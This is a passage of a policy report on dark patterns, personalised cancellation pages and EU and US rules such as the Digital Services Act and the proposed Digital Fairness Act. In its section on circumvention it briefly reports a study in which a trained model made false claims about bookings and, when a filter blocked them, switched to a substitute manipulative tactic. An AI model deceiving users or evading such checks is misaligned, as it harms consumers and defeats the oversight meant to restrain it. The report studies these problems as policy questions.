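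Egypt Independent quotes documents in which some of the company's researchers hoped to identify and change problematic features, including autoplay and endless scrolling. A proposed audit never took place. According to NBC Palm Springs (2026), internal messages suggested concern that outside researchers might recommend changes that product teams would refuse to make.

A company may find harm internally and not disclose it. In July 2026, Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, told a Tennessee jury that a large internal study had documented widespread harmful experiences among young Instagram users. He said Meta had kept the key findings even from its own employees (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*).

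### Which harm should an auditor count?

A company can object that there is no agreed measure of manipulation, so an auditor could pick whichever outcome looks worst. Judging a design by its results, as Ibrahim and colleagues do, leaves open which results to count. Each of the obvious candidates can miss people, as the FTC's allegations against Amazon illustrate in the first four rows here:

| Outcome | How it can miss harm |
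|---|---|
| Refunds | Amazon's online cancellation process refunded at most one monthly charge |
| Repeat attempts to cancel | Some customers left the process early, believing they had already cancelled |
| Complaints | Many customers did not notice the charge |
| Paying without using the service | Amazon encouraged people who had joined by accident to start using their benefits |
| Later regret | People who have stopped thinking about the service may ignore a survey |

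Counting people who pay for a subscription without using it can also exaggerate harm, because some people keep one for occasional use. The Amazon settlement still relied on a version of this measure. According to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*, people who had joined through certain offers and then used few benefits would automatically get $51. This is a sensible way to pay refunds without interviewing millions of people, but low use doesn't prove that any one of them was deceived.

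The choice of measure can greatly change the answer. An expert for the FTC estimated that Amazon had signed up 40 million people without their consent, according to The Law Reporters' *Amazon Trial Opens as FTC Accuses Company of Deceptive Prime Practices*. Amazon's lawyer told the jury that unintended sign-ups affected "a small portion" of customers, as Transport Topics' *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* reports. He also said, citing internal data, that the old cancellation process took about 40 seconds. If that figure covers only people who finished cancelling, it leaves out everyone who gave up.

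An auditor can deal with much of this by choosing several outcomes before seeing the data and comparing each between the guilt-page and plain-page groups. If the guilt page raises refunds, repeat attempts and regret, the company will struggle to explain all three as satisfied customers changing their minds. If the outcomes conflict, the auditor should report the conflict rather than combine them into a single manipulation score.

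### Secrecy, privacy and who pays

Companies have a fair claim to keep some of these records from competitors. A rival could learn a lot from a list of everything Amazon has tested on its sign-up page. But an auditor can read the records under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the findings. Courts already do something similar. The public version of the complaint against Amazon redacts the share of people who began to cancel and did not finish. The FTC and the judge could use that figure, but readers have to take it on trust. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026) argue in *Breaking the extractive digital business model* that authorities should be able to see A/B tests and optimisation goals, which would not require companies to publish them.

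Customers' privacy is a more serious concern, because the log may reveal who was hesitant or short of money. But the auditor doesn't need names to calculate the inverse-propensity estimate, only each person's group, the page, the probability and the outcome. The auditor can run the calculation on the company's computers and take away only totals, and the company can send out the auditor's survey about regret. Deleting the names but keeping the rows is a better compromise than deleting the whole log after 30 days, which would make a 90-day measure of harm impossible.

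Auditors who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to avoid awkward questions. The largest platforms in the EU, for example, choose and pay the auditors who check their compliance with the Digital Services Act. Public funding would remove that conflict, but taxpayers would then pay for checking private companies. It may be enough for a regulator to choose the auditor and bill the company.

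Who chooses an auditor's questions matters at least as much as who pays the auditor. Under the settlement, Amazon pays for an independent supervisor, but the FTC describes the job as monitoring the distribution of refunds, so even an entirely independent supervisor might never look at a sign-up page.

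## What must companies already disclose, and does it work?

An auditor can read a company's records only if the company agrees or a law requires it. The most extensive law of this kind is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Under it, online platforms must tell users something about how the platforms work, and the largest must also open their records to regulators, auditors and some researchers. Elsewhere, laws that bear on learned systems mostly require companies to notify the people affected.

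The DSA covers only platforms that carry other people's material, so many companies that use machine learning to choose their page designs have no duties under it. It applies to Amazon's store because outside sellers use it, but not to a betting site or Netflix. The heaviest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

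### What companies must tell users

Article 27 of the DSA requires all but the smallest platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees and explain why some count more than others. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

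A system that chooses buttons and prompts does not clearly count as a recommender system. The legal definition includes systems that determine the "relative order or prominence" of information on the screen, and a system that decides whether the cancel link is large or faint arguably does that. But even on this reading, the platform would only have to give everyone the same general description. A line such as "we take account of how you have used the service" might be enough, and a subscriber would learn nothing from it about the system's reward or the particular page she was shown.

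Under New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price must state next to the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to stop the law, arguing that the warning would mislead customers who received a discount because of their data. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025 because he considered the statement plainly factual.

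The New York law covers prices but not page design, so a company that charges everyone $10 a month but shows a guilt-inducing page only to hesitant subscribers doesn't have to give notice. Neither does a company that varies its prices at random, as Instacart said it did in its tests. Even if Instacart had used personal data, it's unclear whether the law would cover its crackers, because only the "original" price shown beside the sale price differed. Since 2022, EU consumer law has similarly required online sellers to say when they have personalised a price by automated means, but not how they did it.

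California's new rules on automated decisions require more explanation, but for fewer decisions. From 1 January 2027, a business that lets software replace human judgement in a "significant decision" must tell people beforehand and, if they ask, explain how the system reached its result. In many cases it must also let them opt out. Significant decisions include those about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care, but the rules expressly exclude advertising. Choosing which cancellation page to show is not on the list, and it rarely counts as a significant decision under European data protection law either.

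China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms come closer to identifying the problem. They require services to publish the basic principles and purpose of their algorithms and to let users turn off personalised recommendations, and they forbid algorithms that draw users into addiction or excessive spending. Services that can sway public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. But the published statement of principles, like the European one, describes the system in general and doesn't explain the one page the subscriber wants to know about.

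### Does a notice help the person who reads it?

In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues tested notices similar to the labels companies could be required to put on personalised pages. In a laboratory, they invited people to put money towards reducing carbon emissions and filled in a suggested amount in advance. This default raised contributions. Some participants also read that the default might influence them, what its purpose was, or both. None of these notices reliably weakened the default's effect.

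That is encouraging for a government that wants to nudge people openly, but less so for anyone who hopes that a label will protect consumers. However, people who learn that a default is meant to cut emissions may gladly accept it, while a subscriber who learns that a page is meant to stop her leaving has a reason to resist. The European Commission's privacy experiment is closer to the subscriber's situation because its designs worked against people's stated wishes. In that experiment, a confirmation page that disclosed the personalisation made no reliable difference.

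A notice might still help if people mainly fail to see dark patterns. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, a survey of 406 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. Participants looked at ten interfaces based on real services for 10 to 40 seconds each. Nine contained dark patterns. Participants then described any element that might influence them and what the company hoped to gain from it. After reading an explanation of each design, they rated how likely it was to influence them.

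People generally knew that manipulative designs could affect them, and often recognised them, but this did not enable them to resist. Part of the reason may be that many were unsure what harm the designs could do to them. People under 40 and those educated beyond high school were more likely to spot the designs, so a remedy that relies on recognition would probably help these groups more than others.

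The survey probably overstates how often people notice manipulation in ordinary use, because the researchers told participants in advance that some of the screens contained manipulative elements. An earlier study that Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite found that most people missed the dark patterns in mobile apps until someone told them to look, which suggests that a warning can improve recognition. Participants in the survey also only predicted how they would behave, and people may resist manipulation better or worse than they expect. Still, the survey offers tentative evidence that people who are better at spotting manipulation are better at protecting themselves, so recognition may be useful.

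Some dark patterns work by creating a false belief, which a specific notice could correct. A fake countdown would presumably stop working if the company added the notice "This offer does not end when the timer does", though a company willing to do that would be more likely to remove the timer. Other designs work by making a task tedious, and users who know that an algorithm chose a long cancellation process still have to complete it.

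A general notice also gives subscribers very little information. If a company personalises all its cancellation pages and 2% of them are obstructive, every page has to carry the same label. A subscriber who reads it learns that her page has a one-in-fifty chance of being obstructive, which gives her no reason to act. After a few months of seeing such labels everywhere, she will probably stop reading them, as most people have with cookie banners.

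Notices may be more useful to consumer groups and enforcers than to customers. A consumer group can use New York's label to identify shops that personalise their prices, then send volunteers there with matched baskets to compare prices. If a shop personalises its prices without the label, the attorney general can act without having to prove the prices were unfair.

### What the largest platforms owe regulators and auditors

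Under Article 34 of the DSA, the largest platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services once a year, and again before they launch any feature likely to affect those risks critically. They must consider how their design and algorithms contribute. The risks include damage to consumer protection and serious harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing, so they easily cover manipulative design. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as redesigning their interfaces.

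Platforms must keep the documents that support each assessment for at least three years. According to the law's preamble, these include data on the testing of algorithms. The duty covers only documents that support an assessment, so the rule does not require a platform to keep the experiment log for subscription prompts it never assessed.

Article 37 requires an outside firm to audit each of these platforms every year. The audit covers the platform's main duties under the DSA, including Article 25's ban on manipulative interfaces. Auditors can demand all relevant data and enter the company's premises. Their fee may not depend on the result, and they may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. The platform must publish the report but may first remove confidential information.

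An auditor with these powers could carry out most of the inside audit described earlier, but the DSA doesn't require it to. Under Article 37, the auditor doesn't have to compare the platform's prompts with plain ones or ask customers a month later whether they regret their choice.

Under Article 40, the European Commission or the regulator in a platform's home country can require the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. The testing is the most useful of these for investigating manipulative design, because test results can show that the company knew customers used the service less and regretted paying for it.

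Article 69 allows the Commission to inspect a platform's offices and demand explanations of its algorithms and business practices on the spot. Article 72 allows it to order access to databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts, and make the platform preserve documents. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommender algorithms for the rest of that year. Such an order can't recover records discarded before it arrived, such as the policy that chose a subscriber's page the previous March.

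### What researchers can request

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. The first gives eligible researchers access to data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their reaction counts. This helps with studies of disinformation or fraud, but it doesn't help much with studies of personalised interfaces, because a page that only one logged-in user can see is not public.

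The second route is for "vetted" researchers, who can request internal data if a national regulator approves their project. A 2025 delegated act, a more detailed regulation that the Commission issues under the main law, opened this route at the end of October that year. The act lists A/B test results as an example of what researchers may request. They may also request data about what individual users saw and how they responded. This is the first time people outside the company have had a legal way to get something like an experiment log.

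Researchers can request a platform's data only if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, and are studying a systemic risk in the EU or the measures against it. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if meeting it would expose trade secrets. Researchers also have to describe the data they want, which is difficult when they don't know what the company has tested. To help with this, the delegated act requires platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. Even so, a consumer group with a few odd screenshots would probably need a university partner and a lot of time to get the data.

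The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because it refused to give researchers proper access to public data. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that the company's application procedure was full of obstacles. In an action plan, X has since promised to screen applications faster, provide the data free of charge and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from using software to collect public data. It has six months from July 2026 to do this, followed by an outside audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had advised that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of the way X proposed to audit it.

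### What the risk reports leave out

Platforms have now published three rounds of risk assessments. In their May 2026 brief, Albert and colleagues conclude that these assessments rarely deal with design meaningfully. They write that platforms have mostly avoided assessing the risks of their interfaces and engagement-maximising recommender systems, and have concentrated on "bad actors" who post illegal or prohibited material. The brief gives no count of its own to support this, but its conclusion is consistent with the Knight-Georgetown Institute's comparison of Snap's and YouTube's public reports with their internal documents.

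TikTok's 2025 report shows how a platform can discuss a design risk at some length without assessing it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the report's discussion of users who see one video after another on the same sad or distressing theme. TikTok acknowledges that this can harm people even when each video is within its rules. But it groups this risk with several others, including extended use and social comparison, and gives the whole category one set of ratings: medium-high severity, likely harm, and "medium" risk remaining after TikTok's safeguards.

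A single rating like this can hide differences between users, just as the average result of an A/B test can. If the recommender seriously harms a small group and nobody else, "medium" describes neither group well. The report distinguishes minors from adults, but Isola finds it hard to reconstruct how TikTok assessed the harm from such sequences to either group. The report gives little information on how often similar videos follow the first one, or whether they become more extreme.

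The evidence for TikTok's safeguards is weaker still. The main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but TikTok doesn't disclose how many it allows in a row. To support the "medium" rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works. Isola also criticises TikTok for judging its tools for users by how many people adopt them rather than by what the tools achieve.

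TikTok could get a much better answer by switching the software off for a random group of users, or by making it stricter for them if switching it off seems too dangerous. It could then count the repeated videos shown to this group and to other users, and ask both how they feel. A platform of this size constantly runs such tests for its own purposes, but a reader of the public report can't tell whether TikTok has run this one.

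A case about fraudulent advertisements, not interface design, suggests that a company can report the same risk every year without doing enough about it. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over such advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged in its first four annual reports.

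### What the Commission has been able to prove

The Commission's first fine under the DSA was partly for a deceptive design. X sold its blue checkmark, which people had understood as a sign that an account was genuine, to anyone who paid, without checking who they were. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* identifies this as the part of the decision based on Article 25. The Commission didn't need access to X's algorithms to see the problem, since anyone could see the checkmarks and buy one. Reaching a decision still took nearly two years. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul it, and in September 2026 the US government applied to support X, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

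Meta's forms for reporting illegal content had equally visible faults. Users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach them and saw messages suggesting they consult a lawyer first, which the European Commission called "emotionally manipulative". The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that Meta will cut the number of clicks to two and remove such language. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, these promises are legally binding from 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry them out. This is the clearest practical success so far against an obstructive design. The design closely resembles a long cancellation process, and a volunteer with an account could have documented it by counting clicks.

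The cases on addictive design required more evidence than anyone can see in the interface. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok failed to assess properly how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm its users. The Commission examined internal data and documents as well as the company's risk reports, and it also faults TikTok for ignoring how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It considers TikTok's time-management tools ineffective partly because they are easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

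The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes similar objections to Meta, based on the same kinds of evidence. It says that Meta disregarded information it already had about night-time use and how optimising reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. If this finding stands, it will matter for learned systems in general, because a platform could no longer protect itself by not studying the effects of what it optimises. But heavy use at night doesn't by itself prove that the design caused it, since teenagers also stay up to talk to their friends.

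In November 2026 the European Commission turned to TikTok's recommender system. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even content about sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social network. The officials also said that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems but had not analysed them properly.

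| Case | Status in early December 2026 | What outsiders could see | What came from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's blue checkmark | Fined; X is challenging the decision in court | X sold the mark without checking identities | The fault was visible without internal data |
| Meta's reporting forms | Binding commitments | Number of clicks and wording | The fault was visible without internal data |
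| TikTok's addictive design | Preliminary finding | Endless feed, autoplay, notifications | Internal data and documents, risk reports |
| Instagram's and Facebook's addictive design | Preliminary finding | The same features | Internal data and documents, risk reports |
| TikTok's "rabbit holes" | Preliminary finding | Runs of similar videos | TikTok's own risk assessments |

The two cases with binding results concern designs that anyone could document from the screen. This may be because visible faults are easier to prove, though with so few cases it could be a coincidence. In the cases on addictive design, the Commission used internal data to supplement what it could already see.

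None of the five cases concerns a system that chooses a different button or cancellation page for each person. The rabbit-hole case comes closest, because the Commission objects to what a learned system selects for particular users, but that system selects videos. The Commission is also examining the online shop Shein (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026, in a discussion of addictive design). A case about a shop could bring DSA enforcement closer to designs used to sell things.

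The legal basis for the cases on addictive design is open to dispute. No article of the DSA bans addictive design, so the Commission relies on platforms' duties to assess and reduce risks. It has concluded from these duties that Meta needs to take steps such as disabling infinite scroll by default and making its recommender less "engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls that basis "contestable" and says the finding against Meta makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 35 requires measures to be effective and lists interface changes among them. But a company can reply that the law leaves the choice of measures to the platform. If the Commission adopts final decisions, the courts will probably have to settle this.

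Users and researchers gain little from the evidence the Commission obtains. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission presumes that what it collects in an investigation should stay confidential. Even its reasoning in the X case first came out through Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, who published a partly redacted copy in January 2026 and called it a "secret censorship decision" (Marsh and Seiling, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026). The Commission did not publish all 181 pages until May (MLex, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*, 2026).

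Some of this secrecy has good reasons, including the company's right to defend itself before anyone publishes its files. But it means a user can't rely on the Commission's investigation for the records she needs for her own claim. Albert and colleagues add that neither the DSA's rules on systemic risk nor its rules on dark patterns give consumers any concrete rights against a platform. If the Commission found an experiment showing that a prompt tripled retention among hesitant users, it could use the result to fine the platform, but the users might never hear of the experiment.

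## What would the proposed rules add?

The DSA places no duties on a streaming service that sells only its own subscriptions, however it chooses its cancellation pages. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which would apply to any business that targets consumers in the EU. It would replace the UCPD with a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states instead of through separate national laws. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the UCPD's rules on unfair, misleading and aggressive practices would carry over. A new chapter on "digital fairness" would add rules on manipulative interfaces.

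The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can still change or reject the proposal. They took nearly two years to agree on the DSA. On the same timetable, and with the 12 months the proposal gives businesses to prepare, the new rules would apply from late 2029.

### A ban for every business with a website

Article 10 would ban businesses from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out, the wording closely follows Article 25 of the DSA, but this ban would apply to every trader with an online interface.

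A subscriber who complained about a guilt-inducing cancellation page would not have to show that anyone meant to manipulate her, because the test is the interface's likely effect. Like Article 25, the proposed ban arguably covers the selection system as well as the page. A breach would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority would not have to assess professional diligence separately. It would still need evidence that the page is likely to manipulate people. If the page contains no false statement, the best evidence is the company's own test results.

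Article 25 of the DSA could lose much of its remaining use under the ban unless lawmakers amend its exclusion for practices that the UCPD covers. The DFA would turn references to the UCPD into references to itself, so the exclusion would extend to practices that the DFA covers. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) calls on lawmakers to clarify how the DSA and the DFA fit together. She advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups.

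### The list of banned designs

The proposal also lists ten designs that would always be illegal. For these, an authority would only have to show that the company used the design, not that the design affected anybody. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Ana-Maria Stanciuc, reporting for The Next Web, also mentions false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

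The ban on repeated attempts could cover the earlier sequence of a discount, a list of lost benefits and an offer to pause. Under the proposed list of banned practices, nobody would have to measure the combined effect of these pages, and a volunteer who received the sequence could document it by clicking through.

A single guilt page is a harder case because one appeal to stay is not a repeated attempt, and refusing is not complicated if the cancel link is easy to find. An authority would probably have to rely on the general ban in Article 10.

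The faint cancel link would be easier to deal with. Every online subscription would need a termination button, and people would have to be able to cancel in a few clicks, so a company couldn't make an exception for hesitant subscribers. Reminders before renewal could also reduce the money people lose. Someone who stays for another six months at €10 a month because of the guilt page loses €60, but she would lose only €20 if a reminder prompted her to cancel after two months.

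The Commission could add designs to the list by delegated act, without a new law. This would help when a language model invents an unlisted design, but only after someone notices it, which may take a long time if only 2% of users see it. A company could also argue that a new outright ban is an essential part of the law, and the EU treaties let delegated acts change only the non-essential parts. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power but think it too narrow, because it wouldn't let the Commission update the older part of the blacklist.

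### When the system finds a substitute

Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. It most obviously targets companies that look for a way around the rules, but a learned system can find one without anyone intending it to. Suppose the streaming service drops the guilt page and adds a proper termination button, but still rewards its system for retention and lets it arrange the rest of the page. The system may learn that hesitant people give up on cancelling more often when the button comes after a long survey.

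The model that Williams and colleagues trained switched to a substitute of this kind when a filter blocked its false claims about bookings. If courts judge "any conduct" by its effect, the streaming service would be as responsible for the survey as for a design a manager chose. The service would then have a reason to check what its system does after each ban, or to stop rewarding retention that comes from obstruction.

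### The off switch

Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Businesses would have to let users turn off features if they designed them to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that effect. The foreseeability test suits learned systems because it doesn't depend on anyone's intent. The Commission's press release, *La Comisión refuerza la legislación en materia de protección de los consumidores* (2026), gives persistent notifications as an example. Turning those off would protect users regardless of which message the algorithm would have sent.

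The switch would do little about a cancellation page, which people visit to leave the service. It also wouldn't let users turn off the selection system. If a user disabled autoplay, the service could still learn which subscription offer she finds hardest to refuse.

The Commission considered requiring companies to disable attention-maximising features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds that hard to accept and points to the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed EU action, so it is weak evidence of what the general public wants. Her comparison with cookie banners is more persuasive. Companies made the banners so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules,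 and they could do the same with off switches. Article 29 should forbid this, but it can't be enforced unless someone detects the practice.

She also worries that a company accused of manipulation could point to the off switch in its defence. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that offering a switch does not make a manipulative feature lawful.

### The free bet after a heavy loss

The guilt page might affect anyone who is unsure about leaving, but the free bet is a problem because it targets people who have just lost heavily. The proposal would make it easier to treat such people as vulnerable. The UCPD refers to infirmity, age and credulity, whereas the DFA would include any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A court could then judge the offer by its effect on people who had just lost, instead of on the average customer.

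A large loss might meet that standard, but ordinary tiredness probably would not. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold leaves people out, because exhaustion, loneliness and money worries can all change how someone responds to pressure. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objects that the definition is too broad. It argues that services would have to monitor users and process sensitive data to find out who is vulnerable (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*).

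That concern is fair for a shop that knows little about its customers, but less convincing for a betting company whose system already uses recent losses to choose offers. The company could reduce its risk by processing less data, although removing data on losses might not be enough if the system can infer them from a burst of late-night deposits.

The rules on personalised advertising wouldn't fill the gap. They cover profiling of minors and the use of especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, and a list of lost bets doesn't obviously fall under either. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, that ban does not appear in the article on advertising.

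### How much would a fine deter?

A companion proposal would revise the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation, which governs how consumer authorities work together across borders. The Commission currently coordinates cross-border cases but can't enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Under the proposal, it could investigate companies directly and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Non-EU companies would need a legal representative in the EU. These powers are a major reason for replacing the UCPD with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

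The Commission could act only against "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current CPC Regulation, that means harm in at least two-thirds of the member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. National authorities would still handle smaller cases. In cross-border cases, the maximum fine they can impose would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

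How far this deters a company depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose the streaming service has five million subscribers paying €10 a month, so its annual turnover is €600 million and the largest possible fine is €36 million. In the earlier example, a million people a year try to cancel and the guilt page brings in an extra €2.4 million from those it retains. Let *p* be the chance of receiving the maximum fine in a given year. The page is still profitable on average if

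*p* × €36 million < €2.4 million,

which holds when *p* is below about 6.7%, or one in fifteen. The calculation leaves out lawyers' fees and bad publicity, but it also assumes the maximum fine, which authorities may not impose. A company might reasonably expect to get away with a page that only hesitant subscribers see.

The Commission estimates that the two proposals could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. This figure includes the value of time people would otherwise lose, as well as money. The benefit could be smaller if companies don't expect authorities to find hidden designs.

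### Records of designs and experiments

The current CPC Regulation already lets national authorities demand relevant documents and data in any format and make test purchases under a false identity. An authority that suspected the streaming service could therefore demand its experiment log. But it would learn little if the company had deleted the log, and it might never ask if nobody had noticed the page.

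In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, expects the revised CPC Regulation to involve consumer groups more closely when they submit alerts to the authorities. It notes that business groups have also long called for an update. A few screenshots of different cancellation pages could lead an authority to ask how the company chooses which page to show, though they would not prove that a policy targets hesitant people.

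Article 10 is a ban and does not require record-keeping, so a company could claim to comply without saving the evidence others would need to check. CCIA Europe, an industry group, did not complain about a duty to record experiments in its statement on the day the proposal was published. This is weak evidence that neither the proposal's 40 articles nor the separate regulation on enforcement contains such a duty.

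EDRi's campaigners wanted authorities to see companies' A/B tests and optimisation goals. Lawmakers could also require a design log recording what the company let its system show, who approved it and which alternatives they rejected. For the streaming service, the log would reveal that the company had let its system show the guilt page, and whether anyone had objected. If a language model wrote the pages, the company would have to save the pages as well as the instructions, since people might have approved only the instructions.

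Requiring companies to keep a full experiment log would reveal more about targeting. Storage need not be expensive, since a million visits at 500 bytes each take up half a gigabyte, but protecting customers' privacy would cost more.

A behavioural design impact assessment would require the company to examine how a design affects people's decisions before launching it. This could prevent the guilt page if the company had to compare it with a plain one, report the results separately for hesitant subscribers and fix any problems it found. Without such requirements, the assessment could be as uninformative as TikTok's "medium" rating. The company would also have to repeat the comparison as its system learned, because a page the system showed everyone in January might go only to hesitant subscribers by June.

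### Who should have to prove it?

Even perfect records don't help the subscriber if she can't get them. BEUC has argued for reversing the burden of proof, as have the consumer lawyer Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz and his co-authors, so that the company would have to show that its practice was fair or that it hadn't caused her loss.

The earlier example shows how much this could matter. The guilt page keeps 60 hesitant subscribers, and the plain page would have kept 20. If all a court knows about the subscriber is that she was hesitant, saw the page and stayed, the chance that the page kept her is at least

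(60 − 20) / 60 = 2/3.

That would be enough for a court that decides on the balance of probabilities, but today she has to obtain the figures first. If the burden were reversed, the company would have to produce them, and they would support her claim.

The company could also use these figures to defend itself against some claims. Among the other 800 subscribers, the guilt page would keep 64 and the plain page 80, so the guilt page would keep 16 fewer. If one of those subscribers claimed that the guilt page had made her stay, the company could cite its test to argue that this was unlikely. The company could therefore still win some cases after the burden of proof was reversed, provided it had run a proper comparison and kept the results.

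A company without records would find it harder to defend itself, which gives it a reason to keep them. But a small shop that never ran an experiment would also struggle to prove that its ordinary page was harmless. One answer is to shift the burden of proof to the company only after the customer has produced some evidence, such as screenshots showing that another subscriber got a much easier page. EU discrimination law works similarly. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

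A narrower proposal is to presume that a practice is unfair if the company used opaque optimisation. But "opaque" is hard to define. If it means that nobody can explain the model's calculations, the presumption would cover harmless recommendations from a large neural network and miss a simple rule that targets hesitant subscribers. The presumption would be more useful if it applied when a company can't show what its system was rewarded for, which versions it used and who received them. A company can supply those facts even if it can't explain the model.

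| Rule | Would it prevent the guilt page? | Would it expose the targeting? | Would it help the subscriber prove her case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban (Article 10) | Only if the company expects enforcement | No | Partly, because intent doesn't matter |
| Ten banned designs | Repeated appeals, but perhaps not a single one | No | Yes, if her screenshots show a listed design |
| Termination button | It would prevent the faint link, not the guilt | No | Yes, if the button is missing |
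| Off switch (Article 17) | No | No | No |
| Ban on circumvention (Article 29) | It could stop some substitutes | No | A little |
| Fines from the Commission | In large cases, if detection is likely | Only through an investigation | Only if the findings become public |
| Design and experiment logs | Not directly | Yes, to whoever can read them | Yes, if a court orders disclosure |
| Impact assessment | Yes, if the company must test for harm and act on it | Perhaps | Only if she can obtain it |
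| Reversed burden of proof | Indirectly, by making claims more likely to succeed | Often, since the company would need its data to defend itself | Yes |

### Industry's objections

Technology companies mostly object that the EU already has enough rules. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok all told the Commission's consultation that existing law addresses these harms. *The EU’s proposed Digital Fairness Act*, which the law firm Freshfields wrote before the proposal came out, counts twelve EU laws that already deal with dark patterns. CCIA Europe adds that several authorities would oversee similar practices under different laws, and calls the result an "enforcement maze".

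They are right that much of this conduct is already illegal. But Domínguez de Olazábal replies that this hasn't stopped such designs from spreading, and that authorities have had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. Albert and colleagues also consider the DSA's scope and enforcement insufficient for harmful design. The list of banned designs would therefore change the streaming service's position even where it covers already illegal conduct, because an authority could prove a breach from what the screen shows. The complaint about multiple authorities is stronger, particularly for large platforms. CCIA Europe itself supports better cross-border cooperation through the revised CPC Regulation.

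CCIA Europe also warns that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication or check a security warning. Lawmakers should take this seriously, since a user may dismiss such a reminder several times and still benefit from the next one. They could exempt prompts that protect the user's security or privacy and still ban repeated offers to stay subscribed.

Freshfields argues that digital services improve largely by testing designs quickly, and that detailed rules would halt that process and make services more alike. It also fears that a list of today's bad designs would soon be out of date, a problem the Commission's power to extend the list is meant to solve.

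How much a rule would limit experimentation depends on its type. A duty to keep logs would not forbid any test, though some companies might avoid tests whose results could embarrass them. A ban can still leave many options. If a page has five slots with four options each, banning one option reduces the number of possible versions from 1,024 to 768. A required design restricts companies more, since they could no longer test whether to have a termination button at all. But customers gain little from variety in how to cancel, and a standard button would give auditors a baseline that personalised pages lack, so one screenshot would be enough to show that the button was missing.
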